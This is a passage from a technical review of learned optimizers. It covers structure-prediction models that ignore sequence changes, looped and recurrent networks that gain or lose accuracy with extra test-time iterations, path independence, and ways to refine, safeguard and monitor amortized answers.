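The conclusion rests on chemical reasoning, because experiments did not establish where the molecules would go. The systems also responded to some changes. When Masters and colleagues modified a sugar molecule step by step to fit its pocket less well, Chai-1 moved it away at once, while AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually.

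The same insensitivity appears in predictions of whole proteins. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the replacements expected to be most disruptive. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins, on average. With 20% replaced, its mean confidence score was still 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. Whether the training data had contained similar proteins made no clear difference.

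ESMFold, which does not use alignments, changed its predictions much more than AlphaFold 3 did when 20% to 40% of the amino acids were altered. One possible reason is that an altered sequence still resembles the original protein's relatives closely enough for the alignment to lead AlphaFold 3 to the original fold. Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorized structures.

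These findings do not directly refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who studied AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 has a different design, and placing a small molecule is a different task. Roney and Ovchinnikov also mostly kept the sequence fixed and varied the structure, while the later studies varied the sequence and found that the predicted structure hardly changed. A criterion could rank structures well for natural sequences and still respond too weakly to unnatural ones. Roney and Ovchinnikov did find some sensitivity to the sequence. When they used AlphaFold to design sequences for known structures, 29.1% of the amino acids matched the natural ones, compared with about 5% for random guesses among the twenty types.

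The co-folding failures could come from a poor criterion or from a poor search. To tell which, researchers could have the system score two structures of a protein with a destroyed binding site, one with the molecule in the old pocket and one with it outside. If the system gave the second structure the better score but still predicted the first, its criterion would be usable but its search would have failed to find the better structure. If it gave the first structure the better score, more search with the same criterion would not help.

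## More computation at test time, as a test and as a repair

A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so an experimenter can run it longer than in training without changing any weights. If its answers to unfamiliar problems improve as it runs, it has probably learned a procedure that works toward solutions. If they stay the same or get worse, it may not have learned one, although there are other possible explanations. Extra computation can also repair a poor answer when the user can evaluate the objective.

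### From small mazes to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to mark the shortest path through 9-by-9 mazes. They tested the networks on 13-by-13 mazes, counting an answer as correct only if the whole path was right. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and more than 70% when run for 25.

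The networks also learned to compute prefix sums, which give, for each bit in a string, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. One network settled its answers in order from the start of the string, as a simple program would.

Such networks got worse when run for many more iterations. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original problem back in at every iteration, so errors in the internal state cannot erase it. With the second, the progressive loss, training runs the network for a random number of iterations and then rewards it for finishing from the state it has reached. This discourages behaviour that depends on the iteration number.

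After training on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. The best networks solved 74% of 201-by-201 mazes, using about 2,000 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then swapped in a different maze without resetting the network's internal state. The network with recall still solved the new maze. We would expect this from a solver that keeps correcting its current candidate solution against the problem.

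In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) explains why recall matters. A fixed point is a state that the next iteration leaves unchanged. Without recall, the update rule is the same for every problem, so its fixed points are too, and the problem can only influence which one the network reaches. Labovich proves that these fixed points are almost always isolated, which limits how much the network's answers can vary with the problem. In Labovich's experiments, networks without recall trained on 32-bit prefix sums solved no 512-bit ones.

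### Why extra iterations can fail

A network may have learned a useful procedure that works only for a limited number of iterations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out how this happens in a simplified looped transformer, which reuses its layers in the same way. The network has to predict which nodes of a graph are connected, and its state after t loops is

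Hₜ = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

Here P describes the links in the graph, and each loop triples the number of steps over which the network combines them. E treats all pairs of nodes alike, and the number γ depends on the learned weights. If some training graphs need more loops than the network has, training pushes γ slightly below 1, which reduces the error from the unfinished calculation.

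This small bias compounds. Suppose that after three loops the network keeps 90% of the second term, which carries the information about the graph. It would then keep 5% after six loops and about 0.01% after seven, so it would eventually predict connections that do not exist. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a network trained with three loops on four-node paths was exactly right on 16-node paths with six loops, but wrong with fewer or more. Testing only three and twenty loops would have missed this success.

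Looped language models can have a similar problem. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning tends to fit them to the number of loops used in training. Varying that number at random helps, as does a penalty that keeps the updates stable. Overthinking can also persist in small networks trained with the progressive loss, according to *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026).

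Extra iterations can also take a network into states it never learned to handle. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that solves 55% of the very hard puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme collection. When they gave it grids with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the solution and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answer remained stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles. The network had trained only on very hard puzzles, which gave it little training in keeping a finished grid unchanged. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles eliminated the failure.

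On some hard puzzles, the network converged to a fixed point with a wrong answer, so more iterations could not help. In one example, the wrong fixed point was also a shallow local minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules, much like those where direct optimizers get stuck. But Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that the network minimizes this number.

They also found that the network's loss, averaged over many puzzles, fell smoothly with each iteration. On a single puzzle, the loss typically stayed level for many iterations before dropping suddenly to zero, if it reached zero at all. The smooth average therefore does not show that the network gradually improves each answer.

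Running a changed puzzle or an earlier version of the network can help when more iterations do not. Ren and Liu ran the network, and earlier versions of it saved during training, on copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a majority vote. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why changing the input can help. It uses computer-assisted proofs to show, in 51 separately trained networks for 4-by-4 Sudoku, that such a change can make a wrong fixed point disappear.

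Results also vary between training runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped transformers could add binary numbers much longer than those in training, while others of the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer. The looped transformers' accuracy on longer numbers had a standard deviation of about 0.09 to 0.12 across runs, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which failed consistently. The result of an iteration test therefore applies only to the trained network tested, not to its whole architecture.

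### The same end state from different starts

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, found a property that helps predict when extra iterations will work. A network is path independent if, for a given problem, it ends up in the same state (or the same repeating cycle of states) wherever it starts. For example, repeating the rule "new y = (y + 1)/2" brings y toward 1 from any start, whereas the result of repeating "new y = y + 1" depends on the start and the number of steps.

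Anil and colleagues measured path independence by running a network on one problem twice, first from its usual starting state and then from the end state it had reached on a different problem. The score is the cosine similarity between the two results, with a maximum of 1. On 13-by-13 mazes, one network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the first still solved every maze and the second solved none.

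They also changed path independence directly. Retraining 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states or random numbers of iterations made them more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalizing agreement between different starting states made them less path independent and less accurate on those strings. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

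Agreement between starts also correlated with correctness on individual problems, so a user can check an answer without knowing the right one. But a network can reach the same wrong answer from every start.

### Larger mazes and different mazes

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested two of these earlier networks on mazes that were unfamiliar in other ways, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). With 3,000 iterations, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every maze they tried up to 99 by 99 in size, as long as the mazes otherwise resembled those in training.

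In every training maze, the starting point was a dead end. When the start could have several exits, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for this network and to 94% for Anil and colleagues' path-independent one. More iterations did not fix this. Accuracy also fell sharply when the mazes contained loops, and iterations beyond the thirtieth made no difference.

The mistakes on mazes with loops suggest that the first network had learned to approximate dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. This algorithm works if there is only one route, but it cannot remove a loop because a loop has no dead end. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the algorithm's wrong answers. The match is only approximate, since dead-end filling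 would have solved the mazes where the start had several exits.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be goal misgeneralization. The network still removes dead ends competently in mazes where doing so no longer gives the shortest path. Extra iterations can therefore show that a network uses an iterative procedure without showing that the procedure serves the intended objective.

Adding a small share of mazes with loops to training greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The networks' answers also no longer matched an algorithm the researchers could identify.

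A procedure can also work without settling on a fixed point. On most of the larger mazes, the first network ended up alternating between two internal states that both gave the right path, so a program that ran the network until its state stopped changing would never have stopped.

### Looped models since 2025

Newer networks benefit from far more iterations. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports that running a network for the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to more than 99%, compared with 2.6% for feed-forward models. Easy puzzles needed only one to five iterations.

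Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied how such networks lose solutions they have already found. The 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model solved 62.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 468 layers of computation but only 58.1% after 1,872. In a separate comparison, the model reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers, so the decline did not continue indefinitely.

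The model passes each new state on in full, even if it is worse than the previous one. Li and colleagues' alternative, InfiLoop, instead moves part of the way:

new state = old state + γ × (candidate − old state)

The network sets γ between 0 and 1 by comparing a learned score for the candidate with the scores of earlier ones. InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the puzzles after 1,872 layers and 92.7% after 24,960. On average, γ was about 0.40 before the network found a solution and 0.91 at the step that completed it. Candidates that gave a fully correct grid had a median score of 7.25, compared with 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for those with 33. Removing the score reduced accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points.

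This is unusually direct evidence of an internal criterion. The designers built in a place for a score, but training made the score track the grid's correctness. InfiLoop therefore fits the definition of an internal optimizer, at least on Sudoku. But the test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, so the result does not show whether the score remains reliable on puzzles unlike those it was trained on.

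The evidence for looped language models is more mixed. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra loops greatly improved one model's performance on reasoning tasks, and that the model showed signs of path independence. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that when models run for longer than in training, those that converge to a fixed point keep processing text in the same stages, while the stages drift in other models.

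But *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found little sign that such models do more work on harder problems. The models changed their leading prediction about equally often at all five difficulty levels in a set of mathematics problems. One model did change its prediction 30% more often on three-digit arithmetic than on one-digit arithmetic. We would expect a clearer relationship with difficulty if the loops searched until they found a solution.

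### Repairing an answer when the objective is available

The networks above iterate without access to the true objective. If a user can compute it, ordinary optimization can start where the network stops.

In a variational autoencoder, the program takes gradient steps to raise the bound L, starting from the encoder's means and variances for one image and leaving the decoder unchanged. With exact gradients and small enough steps, L never falls. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from random samples, so a single step can lower L.

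Refinement can close the amortization gap but not the approximation gap. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the decoder, so a hundred steps can use up most of the time the encoder saved.

Semi-amortized models build refinement into training. For variational autoencoders, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues proposed learning the starting point this way in 2018, and Marino, Yue and Mandt proposed learning the update rule the same year. A learned step can make more progress than a gradient step on familiar problems, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the answer on unfamiliar ones. It can fail in the same ways as the learned optimizers described earlier.

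The 2025 framework by Mittal and colleagues applies learned refinement more widely. Many amortized models can read only a limited amount of data about a task at once, so the framework refines the solution over one small batch after another, as stochastic gradient descent does. The researchers report better performance for all three types of amortized system they distinguish.

#### Warm starts

A warm start uses the network's answer as the starting point for a classical solver. If the problem has a single minimum and the solver is sure to find it from any start, a bad prediction can only slow the solver down. If there are several local minima, the prediction can also determine which one the solver finds.

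With the earlier family f(y; a) = ½ay² − y, the benefit can disappear. Solver A, the straight line fitted to problems with a between 1 and 2, provides the starting point for a classical solver that takes gradient steps of size 0.1. At a = 1.5, the line predicts 0.69 and the right answer is 0.67, so the warm start saves about 20 steps compared with starting at 0. At a = 4, the line predicts −0.50 and the right answer is 0.25. The prediction is further from the right answer than 0 is, so the solver needs about two more steps than it would from 0. Evaluating f at both points and starting from the one with the lower value avoids this problem and takes two extra evaluations.

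#### Safeguards

A safeguard allows a solver to use learned steps without trusting them. The program accepts a learned step only if it lowers the objective enough, for example if

f(new y) ≤ f(old y) − c × ‖gradient at old y‖²

where c is a small positive constant. Otherwise it takes an ordinary gradient step, small enough to pass the same test. (The step-halving solver from the earlier example shortened its step instead.)

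For the same family with a = 4 and c = 0.05, the gradient at the starting point y = 0 is −1, so f must fall by at least 0.05. A learned step of 2/3 would move y to 0.67 and raise f from 0 to 0.22, so the program rejects it. A gradient step of 0.1 would move y to 0.1 and lower f to −0.08, so the program accepts it.

The test demands a minimum improvement because tiny improvements could go on forever without reaching a solution. Adding up the inequality over T steps gives

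smallest squared gradient so far ≤ (f at the start − lowest possible f) / (cT)

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the solver gets arbitrarily close to a point where the slope is zero, however bad the learned steps are. If f has only one such point and it is the minimum, that point is the solution. Otherwise, the solver might approach a poor local minimum.

Each check requires an evaluation of f. A strict test also blocks steps that raise f temporarily but lead to lower values later, as large steps did in the noisy training example. The guarantee assumes exact values of f and its gradient, so it does not directly apply to noisy estimates.

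### Likelihood regret as an alarm

The amount by which refinement improves an answer can also reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed this for variational autoencoders in 2020 under the name likelihood regret. In the earlier notation, a simple version is

regret(x) = L[q*] − L[q]

This is the amortization gap for a single input. The bound L alone does not reliably detect inputs outside the training distribution, because a model can give simple images a high score even if they look nothing like its training data.

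Suppose z has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is z plus noise with variance 1. The best answer for x is a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. If the encoder outputs the right variance but a mean of m, the regret is (m − x/2)² nats. Suppose the encoder never outputs a mean above 1, because x was rarely above 2 in training. At x = 8 it outputs 1 instead of 4, and the regret is 9 nats.

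An engineer could use this as an alarm by measuring regret on familiar images held out from training and setting the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. Training images would give too low a threshold, since encoders fit them better than new ones. The alarm requires a separate optimization for every input, which loses much of the speed gained by amortization.

An input can be unfamiliar and still have low regret. An encoder that had learned the formula x/2 would have zero regret at x = 8, although that value is more than five standard deviations from the average. The alarm detects inputs where the encoder does badly by the decoder's standard, so it also misses cases where the decoder is wrong.

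### The right objective at run time

All of these repairs depend on having the right objective at run time. A safeguard that tests the wrong objective will accept harmful steps, and a solver with a warm start will return a good solution to the wrong problem. If a power line fails and nobody updates the limits in the program, refining the plan cannot prevent an overload.

The objective can also be wrong because the network learned it incorrectly. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger experiments with sparse autoencoders, most of the loss came from the learned dictionary, and no amount of refinement with that dictionary could have removed that loss.

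For many tasks, nobody has an exact, practical formula for the right objective, such as the energy of a protein or the quality of an essay. Engineers can optimize a learned score instead, but the score may be least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs where the network most needs repair.
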